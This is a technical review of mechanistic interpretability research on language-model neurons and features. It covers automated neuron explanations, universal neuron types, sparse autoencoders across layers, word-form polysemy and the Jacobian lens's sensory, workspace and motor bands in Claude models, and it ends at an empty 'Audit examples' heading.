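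The OpenAI team also looked for directions in layer 10's activation space that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe and simulate it, adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. So a layer with poorly explained neurons can contain directions that are easy to describe. However, the procedure optimised the score itself, and a direction can fit a description well without being one that GPT-2 XL uses.

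### Neuron types and where they occur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, offer a way to examine what changes between early and late layers. They studied five copies each of GPT-2 small (12 layers) and GPT-2 medium (24 layers), with each copy trained from different random starting weights. They expected a neuron that reappears in every copy to be more likely to have a single meaning.

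The researchers compared five copies of each model. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, calculated the same way after randomly rotating the other copies' activations, and called the neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The best matches tended to lie at similar depths, which suggests that neurons specialise by layer.

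To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automatic tests on their activations. Each test took a yes-or-no property of a token, such as containing a digit, and calculated

1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

where v is the neuron's activation and β is the share of tokens with the property. The result is 1 if the property completely determines the activation, and 0 if knowing it does not narrow the range of activations at all.

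The most common type, unigram neurons, respond to one particular word or piece of a word. Letter neurons, a subclass of these, respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal letter neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. They looked for previous-token neurons, such as one that is active just after a comma, by shifting the labels by one position. They looked for position neurons using a test from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), which measures how much information a token's position in the text gives about whether the neuron is active. Other neurons respond to grammatical categories, or to topics such as medicine or places in Japan.

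These tests concern what activates a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues identified another group of neurons by their output weights, without running the model on text. They compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding matrix to see how strongly the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. They described the distribution of these effects by its kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens receive far larger effects than the rest, and its skew, which shows whether the effects are mostly positive or negative.

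If a neuron raises the logits of four tokens in a 100-token vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the distribution of its effects across the vocabulary has a kurtosis of about 23, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and a skew of +4.7. This makes it a prediction neuron. A neuron that lowers those four logits instead has the same kurtosis but a skew of −4.7, which makes it a suppression neuron.

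| Type | How researchers identify it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram and letter neurons | Activations compared with token labels | Mostly the first two layers |
| Position neurons | Link between activity and place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Previous-token neurons | Token labels shifted by one position | Most often layers 4–6 |
| Grammar neurons | Activations compared with grammatical labels | Spread throughout |
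| Topic neurons | Activations compared with text sources and topics | No particular depth reported |
| Prediction neurons | Output weights with high kurtosis and positive skew | Increasingly common after the halfway point |
| Suppression neurons | Output weights with high kurtosis and negative skew | Mainly the last few layers |

The patterns in the last two rows held in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and, broadly, in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They match the last two of the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B* reports a related pattern in a newer model, where the neurons whose outputs align best with single tokens are also mostly in later blocks.

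Some neurons have a clear function that neither kind of test would reveal. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights but hardly changes any token's score relative to the others. When Gurnee and colleagues raised its activation, the final rescaling step pushed all the scores closer together, which made the model's predictions less certain but left the ranking mostly the same. Another neuron, in layer 4, makes an attention head in layer 5 attend to the start of the text, which largely switches the head off. Layer 4 is less than a fifth of the way through the model, so neurons best understood by their effects are not confined to the end.

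### Why a prediction neuron can score badly

An imaginary neuron that raises the probability of a year as the next token might be active on "in" after "she moved to Oslo", on "of" after "the summer", and on the opening bracket before someone's date of birth. These tokens have little in common. If GPT-4 describes the neuron as responding to prepositions and brackets, the simulation will wrongly predict activity on "in the kitchen". A better description would be "places where a year is likely to come next", but GPT-4 would still have to estimate how strongly GPT-2 predicts a year at each token, which is much harder than recognising a word on a list.

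Activations are more misleading for suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that lower the probability of years are far more active when the next token is a year. They suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and help correct overconfident predictions. A description based on activations would correctly connect these neurons with years but give the wrong impression of how they affect the probability of a year.

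Neurons of this kind do not always score low. Bills and colleagues found some that GPT-4 could describe by the coming word, including one active where "from" was likely to follow. OpenAI still listed as a limitation that the method does not explain a neuron's effect on the output. For example, a neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the input-side description would be the same in both cases.

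In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared descriptions based on top-activating text with descriptions based on the tokens that the output weights favour. The units they tested included 80 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the input test, a language model used each description to write sentences that should activate the neuron and sentences that should not. Descriptions based on top-activating text passed for about 86% of the neurons, and those based on output weights passed for 71%. In the output test, a judge used each description to pick which of three samples was generated with the unit amplified. Descriptions based on output weights did better on this test, for both neurons and SAE features.

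One feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either description alone is incomplete, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that descriptions based on output weights captured a unit's effect worst in early layers and improved gradually with depth. This is the opposite of the trend in GPT-2 XL's input-side scores, which fits the expected order of processing. But these descriptions rely on the unembedding matrix, so they may do worse in early layers partly because of the same format mismatch that affects the logit lens there.

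Neuron types probably explain only some of the decline in GPT-2 XL's scores. Prediction neurons don't account for the early drop, because they become common only after the halfway point and the average score is already low at layer 10. The disappearance of unigram neurons fits that drop better, since they have the simplest input-side descriptions. The types also cover few neurons. Between 1% and 5% of neurons are universal, and the pre-activation values of the rest usually follow something close to a bell curve, so these neurons have no clear "on" state for a short phrase to describe. None of these studies has matched types to scores neuron by neuron, because OpenAI scored GPT-2 XL, while Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons in smaller related models.

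### Errors in the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) questioned the explanation scores. They audited a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each neuron's explanation, and the researchers checked whether these activated the neuron. They also collected tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

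Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of what activated it. One neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to days of the week was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday. Within this top group, higher-scoring descriptions were not more accurate (correlation −0.1).

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose GPT-4's description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five random ones. The first five all contain 2000, so the mistake can show up only if a random passage mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. Descriptions therefore almost never lose points for being too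 broad, which is the fault the OpenAI team itself noticed most often.

The audit counts any activation above zero as a response, so a neuron with a strong main meaning scores lower if it also activates faintly on other text. This strict threshold may lower the 50% figure, but it doesn't account for neurons that fail to activate on a word their explanation covers, such as "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons with related descriptions, using tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Choosing neurons by their GPT-4 scores worked about as well as choosing them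 at random, except for descriptions about numbers, which did better. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept in the test sentences had much larger effects.

These effects also depended on depth. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. In the middle and later layers, the researchers saw an effect only when they replaced activations across several consecutive layers at once. No single neuron changed the answer in any task. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) likewise found that deleting universal neurons in the first layer changed the model's predictions disproportionately.

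The first set of errors makes the depth curve too high and its slope uncertain. If descriptions are equally over-broad at every layer, the whole curve should move down evenly. The true decline is shallower than the scores suggest if early descriptions are more often too broad, and steeper if late ones are. Huang and colleagues' figures are averages over all 300 neurons, so they can't show which case holds. The sample also comes from the best 0.6% of neurons, while the curve mostly reflects the rest.

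Even if the curve's slope is accurate, the causal results limit the conclusions it supports. The curve measures how well short phrases predict a neuron's strong activations at each depth. A late layer could score badly because its neurons work in groups, or because the residual stream holds the same information elsewhere, and neither would make the layer's computation impossible to understand.

### What replaced the method

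Few researchers would now use these scores to compare layers. Much of the later work describes SAE features instead of neurons, and tests the descriptions with cheaper methods than token-by-token simulation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. The models that write the descriptions have also changed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of example explanations and found that a model generally explains its own features better than a different model does, even a much more capable one.

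Researchers have begun to favour neurons again as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends getting as far as possible with neurons before turning to learned dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. In late layers, more than half of the transcoders' activity came from features that closely match a single neuron of the original model. The late-layer neurons that GPT-4 described poorly may therefore still be sound units of analysis.

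## Llama 3.1 neurons: whether meaning stays the same from layer to layer

The descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons were based on the text that activates them. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, fellows in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, instead judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, researchers could describe a neuron in the middle of a model in the same terms as one closer to the end. Studies with sparse autoencoders seem to conflict with this finding, because the features they find change from layer to layer.

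### What a neuron adds

In Llama and most other recent language models, each neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them, g and u, read the residual stream x, and the third, w, is the vector that the neuron adds to it. The neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and it adds a × w. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g · x acts as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If g · x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.3.

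GPT-2's neurons have no separate gate, and their activations never fall far below zero. A gated neuron can have a large positive or negative activation, so it can add either its output vector w or −w, and the two may promote different words. Training fixes w, so the input determines only the sign and the amount. Steering has the same form, since researchers add a vector v, scaled by α, to the activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

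The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, about 90% of the way through this 32-layer open-weight model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Hacking software and the Bible have little in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

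The sign also matters here because the neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds −w. The words that w promotes therefore describe a direction that the neuron hardly ever adds.

### One concept at a time

Under superposition, a neuron's output vector w could be a mixture, such as the sum of a direction for "John" and a direction for "photosynthesis". Each time the neuron activated for the Gospel of John, it would also push the model slightly towards photosynthesis, and other neurons would have to cancel the error. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can therefore activate on many unrelated inputs and still contribute only one concept each time.

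The study used the Jacobian lens to find out what an output vector promotes. The lens shows only single tokens, so it could make neurons seem to have fewer meanings than they do. It can't distinguish the program called John from John the evangelist, because "John" is the same token for both, and it could miss a second concept that has no one-word name.

Tigges and colleagues instead counted the roles each neuron plays across contexts. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the contexts in which it plays the same role. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was far more important than the rest. By this count, a neuron could have several roles without ever adding two concepts at once.

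The descriptions of Llama 3.1 neurons also predicted activity far better than the GPT-2 XL descriptions did. A judge model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a deleted neuron's strong activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage. However, random text is an easy comparison, and both tests favour strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

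This model's predictions depend mostly on its strongest activations. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

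At that scale, even a 1% rate of mixing could matter. If it applied to all 286,000 neurons, nearly 3,000 of them would add a second, unrelated concept at a single token. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two studies used different models and the rate may differ between strong and weak activations. Still, it shows that clean neurons alone would not make a model's computation short enough for a person to follow.

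Shone and Dunlap similarly concluded that a model spreads a fact over many neurons, but that each neuron's contribution is still interpretable. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

### Moving an output to another layer

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sets out the case against a shared meaning across layers. The residual stream has no built-in basis, so each layer may store a concept along whichever direction suits later computation. The paper argues that only the last layers have to match the unembedding matrix. A direction that stands for "John" at layer 10 might then mean something else at layer 20.

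Shone and Dunlap tested whether meaning stays the same from layer to layer in Llama 3.1 by adding neurons' output vectors at other layers. If each layer encoded meaning differently, a vector moved to another layer should lose its effect or have an unrelated one. They found that the vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, and concluded that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis.

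The structure of a transformer suggests why this might happen. A neuron in layer 25 reads the sum of everything the earlier layers have added, and it has only one pair of input vectors to detect "John" in that sum. If layer 5 wrote "John" along one direction and layer 15 along another, the neuron would have to respond to both, and so would every other neuron that uses the information. A shared direction avoids this duplication. The argument is weaker for information that only the next layer or two will use, because few neurons would have to handle a separate direction.

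"Most layers" allows for exceptions, and related evidence suggests they may be near the two ends of the model. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Its readings are noisy before that range and collapse towards the model's output after it. The same percentages would correspond to layers 12 to 28 in Llama 3.1, though the limits may differ there. If they hold, the "John" neuron is close to the upper limit, and a vague reading from a neuron in layer 3 would be weak evidence that the neuron's output has no clear meaning.

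Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on output weights perform poorly in early layers, which is another reason to doubt that the whole model shares one basis. If every layer used the same basis as the output, the unembedding matrix should decode early neurons about as well as late ones. Perhaps the middle layers share a basis that the last layers convert into the output format. Alternatively, many early neurons may prepare information for later layers without promoting any particular word.

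Moving an output to another layer can also change its effect when the code stays the same. For example, the layer 4 neuron in GPT-2 medium largely switches off an attention head in layer 5. If researchers moved the neuron's output to layer 6, the head would already have run. The vector would still point in the same direction, but nothing would respond to it in the same way. A failed move could therefore mean either that the code changed or that the vector no longer reached the components that respond to it. Researchers would need to check which components use the vector to tell these explanations apart.

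Neurons are appealing for safety work because they come with the model and need no further training. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the tokens they promote. These neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. The neurons' output vectors steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

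### Features that last for only a few layers

When each layer has its own SAE, it is hard to tell whether a feature in one layer is the same as a feature in the next. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. They used Pythia language models. They expected an SAE unit to switch on at some layer and stay on in all later layers, because transformers preserve information in the residual stream.

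Across 10 million tokens, most units were active at many layers. For a single token, however, a unit was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues divided a unit's activation at each layer by its total across layers and calculated the variance of the resulting distribution over layers. If a unit is active only at layer 3 for half of its tokens and only at layer 9 for the other half, the variance is 0 for any one token. Over all tokens, the average layer is 6 and the variance is 9. A unit equally active at layers 3 and 9 on every token would have a variance of 9 both for each token and over all tokens.

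The first ratio compares the average variance within a unit, over all its tokens, with the variance over all units together. It would be 0% if every unit belonged to a single layer and 100% if all units had the same average layer. In the Pythia models it was between 54% and 86% and rose with model size. The second ratio compares a unit's variance for a single token with its variance over all tokens, and was only about 1%.

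By a rough calculation, a unit stays on for an average of two or three layers at a given token, although it may stay on much longer at some tokens and for only one layer at many. If activity were spread evenly over a 24-layer model, the total variance would be (24² − 1)/12, or about 48. With a first ratio of 70%, a typical unit would have a variance of about 34 over all its tokens. One per cent of that is 0.34, which falls between the variance of a unit equally active at two neighbouring layers (0.25) and that of one equally active at three (0.67).

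In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared separate SAEs by measuring statistical relationships between features in adjacent layers. Many features passed through from the previous layer. Others were close to logical combinations of earlier features, and some became more specialised in later layers. For instance, a feature for "John" and a feature for religious text might both feed a later feature that is active only for John the Evangelist.

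### Whether the findings conflict

Shone and Dunlap list both of these studies among the evidence that representations change with depth, but the two methods measure different things. An SAE shows which directions are strongly present at a layer for a given token, while moving a neuron's output tests the effect of a direction once it is there. Directions could keep the same meanings throughout the model even if different ones are active at each layer.

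Part of the multi-layer SAE result supports a shared basis. If every layer had its own code, each dictionary unit should belong to one layer, and the first ratio would be near zero instead of 54–86%. Lawson and colleagues also found that one dictionary for all layers rebuilt the activations about as well as separate dictionaries did. This is weaker evidence, because their main dictionaries had 64 units for every number in the activation vector, leaving plenty of room for units that serve only some layers.

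They also tested directly whether a change of code could explain why units switch off so soon. Before passing activations to the SAE, they used the tuned lens to translate each layer's activations into a format closer to the last layer's. If a concept continued in a different code, translation should have kept its unit on for more layers. The findings were much the same. However, the tuned lens learns only one translation for each layer, so it could miss a code that changes differently for different concepts.

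The way an SAE selects its units can also make them seem to disappear. This one kept only the 32 most active units at each layer. The residual stream grows longer with depth, and the researchers rescaled the activations before passing them to the SAE. Suppose an early layer adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 10, and the stream later reaches length 40. The vector has gone from a fifth of the stream's length to a twentieth. Its unit may now fall outside the top 32 even though no layer has removed or changed the vector.

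Combination and specialisation don't require the code to change either. The feature for John the Evangelist can appear along a new direction while the original direction for "John" stays in place. The two kinds of evidence would conflict only if the same direction had different effects at different layers, and the SAE studies did not test that. A direct test would be to add the direction of a multi-layer SAE unit at each layer where the unit is active and compare the effects on the output.

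Model size may also matter. In larger Pythia models, activations at adjacent layers were more similar and units were spread over more layers. The Pythia family is older than Llama 3.1, and most of its models are smaller than 8 billion parameters. Training a multi-layer SAE on Llama 3.1 would show whether its units stay active across more layers than Pythia's do.

A stable output doesn't make a neuron's inputs easier to describe. The "John" neuron's output is stable, for example, but its triggers are confusing. A late layer could therefore do badly on input-side scores even if its neurons' outputs are easy to read, so the low scores for GPT-2 XL's later layers are compatible with a fixed basis.

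### Polysemantic neurons and shared word forms

Some of the confusion on the input side may come from ambiguous words. If a neuron is active for both a lender and a riverside, it may be responding to the word "bank" instead of storing two concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two explanations with a 2 × 2 factorial design, which varies word and meaning independently:

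| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

One study used 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. It compared the MLP activations at the target word for pairs of sentences in nine transformers with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sentences that shared only a word had more similar activations than sentences that shared only a meaning. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

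To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

R = (word only − meaning only) / (both − neither)

where each term is the average similarity of the sentence pairs that share those things. R is easier to interpret if a shared word adds an amount W to the similarity and a shared meaning adds an amount M. The formula then becomes (W − M)/(W + M). A value of 0 means that the two matter equally, and the word's share of the total is (1 + R)/2.

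In the smallest GPT-2, R fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, so the word's share fell from 87% to about 65%. This decline fits the expected order of processing, in which word forms come before meaning. But R stayed above zero at every layer in all nine models, so the word always mattered more than the meaning. A neuron in GPT-2's last layers may therefore respond to a spelling just as an early one does.

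Ait Hou and Hwa's own comparison casts doubt on their conclusion that the effect is not simply inherited from the token embeddings. They proposed that an R above the embeddings' value would show that the layers had created some of the effect, but the embeddings scored 0.71–0.88, higher than most of GPT-2's layers. The simpler interpretation is that word form enters with the embeddings and its influence weakens as attention adds context.

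GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the word "bank" it lacks the later context that a human reader can use. When "the bank" opens a sentence, the preceding text often doesn't show which meaning applies, and some of the measured word effect comes from this missing context. BERT and ELECTRA use context from both directions, and their R fell more steeply with depth.

Shared word forms explain less polysemanticity than the paper's title suggests. Among neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word form, but this figure applies only to inputs that contain ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure for word form in GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons at layer 6 and 10.4% on average across all layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only the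 50 strongest detectors of each word.

To test whether some neurons separate meanings, researchers switched off 142 neurons selected for one meaning of a word and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. For one set of meanings, perplexity rose by 2.62 on matching sentences and by 0.10 on sentences with the other meaning. For the opposite set, it rose by 0.55 on matching sentences and fell by 0.10 on the others. Switching off random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, so only the first set shows a clear effect. Neurons that strongly separate two meanings made up less than 1% of the total.

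SAEs did not remove the problem. In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer responded about equally to both meanings of a word, and a dictionary four times larger gave almost the same result. The range for a Pythia model was 19–36%. But some of these features may have nothing to do with word form. Ait Hou and Hwa's example, from layer 8 of GPT-2, responds about equally to the different meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active that often will usually respond equally to both meanings of a word, whatever it represents.

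The "John" neuron is similarly ambiguous on the output side. It sits 90% of the way through the model, where adding the same word for both Johns is useful because the next token is "John" in either case. Its output doesn't contain the information that determines whether "the Ripper" or "the Evangelist" follows, so the model has to represent that difference somewhere else.

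## Claude Sonnet 4.5 read layer by layer with the Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron's output promotes. Researchers at Anthropic had developed the lens to read whole activations, including concepts that a model uses but never writes down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model were mostly noise, but later versions of the lens gave clearer readouts from these layers, so at least some of the noise comes from the tool.

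### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens computes softmax(W_U norm(h)), where h is the residual stream at some layer, norm is the model's last rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. It assumes that the layer uses the same coordinates as the output, so that, for example, "Mars" lies along the same direction in both. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the model, where few layers remain to change the residual stream, but risky in earlier layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called the logit lens useful but often brittle, and developed the tuned lens as a refinement in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

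The Jacobian lens takes its correction from the model's own derivatives. Suppose that researchers add a very small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The remaining layers carry the change forward, and the final activation at position t′ shifts by approximately

Δh_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes as one number in the activation at layer ℓ changes. Position t′ can be t or any later position, because attention carries information forward through the text.

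A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept and the use it makes of that concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ gives the direction for one token at layer ℓ. Researchers can add, remove or swap these directions to test whether the model uses them.

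Suppose that activations contain only two numbers, which at the output are the scores for "tea" and "coffee". W_U is then the identity, and this example omits the rescaling step. At layer ℓ the activation is h = (2, 1), and the logit lens reads "tea" with a probability of 73%. The remaining layers add (h₂ − h₁, h₁ − h₂), which here equals (−1, 1). The final activation is therefore (1, 2), and the model outputs "coffee". The Jacobian of the final activation with respect to h has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two numbers. Multiplying it by h gives (1, 2), and the Jacobian lens correctly reads "coffee" at layer ℓ.

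Because J is an average over contexts, a readout describes what an activation usually leads to, which may differ from what it leads to in a particular prompt. Suppose the later layers swap the numbers in three quarters of contexts and leave them unchanged in the rest. J then has the rows (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25), and the scores become 1.25 and 1.75. The lens's top word is still "coffee", but in a quarter of contexts the model will write "tea".

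One prompt in the Anthropic study required the model to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour. As depth increased, the Jacobian lens read "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but produced meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens read the final answer, "red", from 38% onwards.

Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the other two lenses did. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic and rhyme planning. Deleting its directions also disturbed the model's output about twice as much on the two-step questions. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a strength because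 they designed the lens to reveal intermediate steps.

### Three bands and their boundaries

The study samples 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5 and numbers them from 0 to 100 by relative depth. Neighbouring samples are about four percentage points apart, which limits how precisely anyone can place a boundary.

To look for bands, the researchers used centered kernel alignment. For each layer, this method lists how similar every token's lens vector is to every other token's, then measures how well the lists from two layers agree. The layers fell into three blocks: an early one covering about a third of the model, a long middle one and a short late one. Four further statistics placed the boundaries at about 38% and 92%:

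| Statistic | Before about 38% | Between about 38% and 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Steep increase |
| Kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few tokens stand out | Near zero | High | Lower |
| How often the same top token persists at nearby positions, compared with shuffled text | Near chance | Well above chance | Back towards chance |
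| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

The researchers call the bands sensory, workspace and motor. The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

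Early activations mainly reflect the input. At the first layer, the residual stream contains little beyond the identity of the current token. After a few more layers, the lens can sometimes identify the token's concept, for example when the token is a country's name. It doesn't yet show conclusions the model has drawn from the wider text.

All the statistics in the table come from the lens, so a fault in the lens could produce the lower boundary. To check this, the researchers gave the model artificially ambiguous words. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two,

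(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and recorded the activation at every layer. They then measured how far the activation lay along the line from the one for pure B (0) to the one for pure A (1). In early layers this share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, as if the model had settled on one country. This measurement does not use the lens.

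The result supports a real but gradual change in the model around the lower boundary. The switch became steadily sharper between about 21% and 42%. The result also concerns only the choice between two countries, and a model might hold other readable concepts before making such a choice. In some other models the blocks merged more gradually, and the researchers acknowledge that sampling only some of the layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

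The upper boundary of the middle band depends more on judgement, because next-token predictions sometimes appear in that band too, and the researchers offer no principled way to distinguish a concept the model is reasoning with from a word it is about to write. The lenses converge near the output, as expected, because J approaches the identity as fewer layers remain.

### Evidence that the model uses the middle band

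A readout could be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information, so most of the experiments change the activation and check the effect on the answer. In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens output was "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

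A second version of this test used concept vectors, each calculated as the average activation for "Tell me about" a concept minus the average for 100 other concepts. Each vector was split into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder, and the two parts were rescaled to equal strength. The lens part contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Information about a concept therefore lies mostly outside the lens directions, but the model relies on the small part inside them when it reports the concept.

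Multi-step questions gave similar results. To answer how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify a spider without writing the word. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions like this, swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5, 70% for Opus 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

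Swapping the intermediate concept, spider, took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that swapping the concept changed the answer directly because the spider direction contained some of the answer.

Arithmetic shows the order of the steps more clearly. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens's top-ranked number on Opus 4.5 was 21 at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers checked these depths without the lens, by adding the average difference between activations for the correct intermediate value and for another value. Altering 21 changed the answer only at around 71%, and altering 42 did so at around 79%. For this calculation at least, the lens identified the layers where the model uses each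 intermediate value.

The representation of a word can have different effects at different depths within the band. In 63 tests, the model read a sentence that implied something without naming it, then had to name either that thing or another of the same kind. For example, a sentence about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France. Deleting the "France" direction between 38% and 54% of the model's depth hardly affected its ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Deleting the direction between 75% and 92% made it less likely to name France in either task. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the word, and the late one to produce it.

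A concept in the workspace should also be available for many purposes. To test this, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another while asking different questions about it. If the model treats the "China" direction as the country under discussion, it should give China's capital, language and continent when asked for them. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, success ranged from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept was weak in the lens, so the model may represent small numbers in another form or use them outside the workspace.

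### Audit examples

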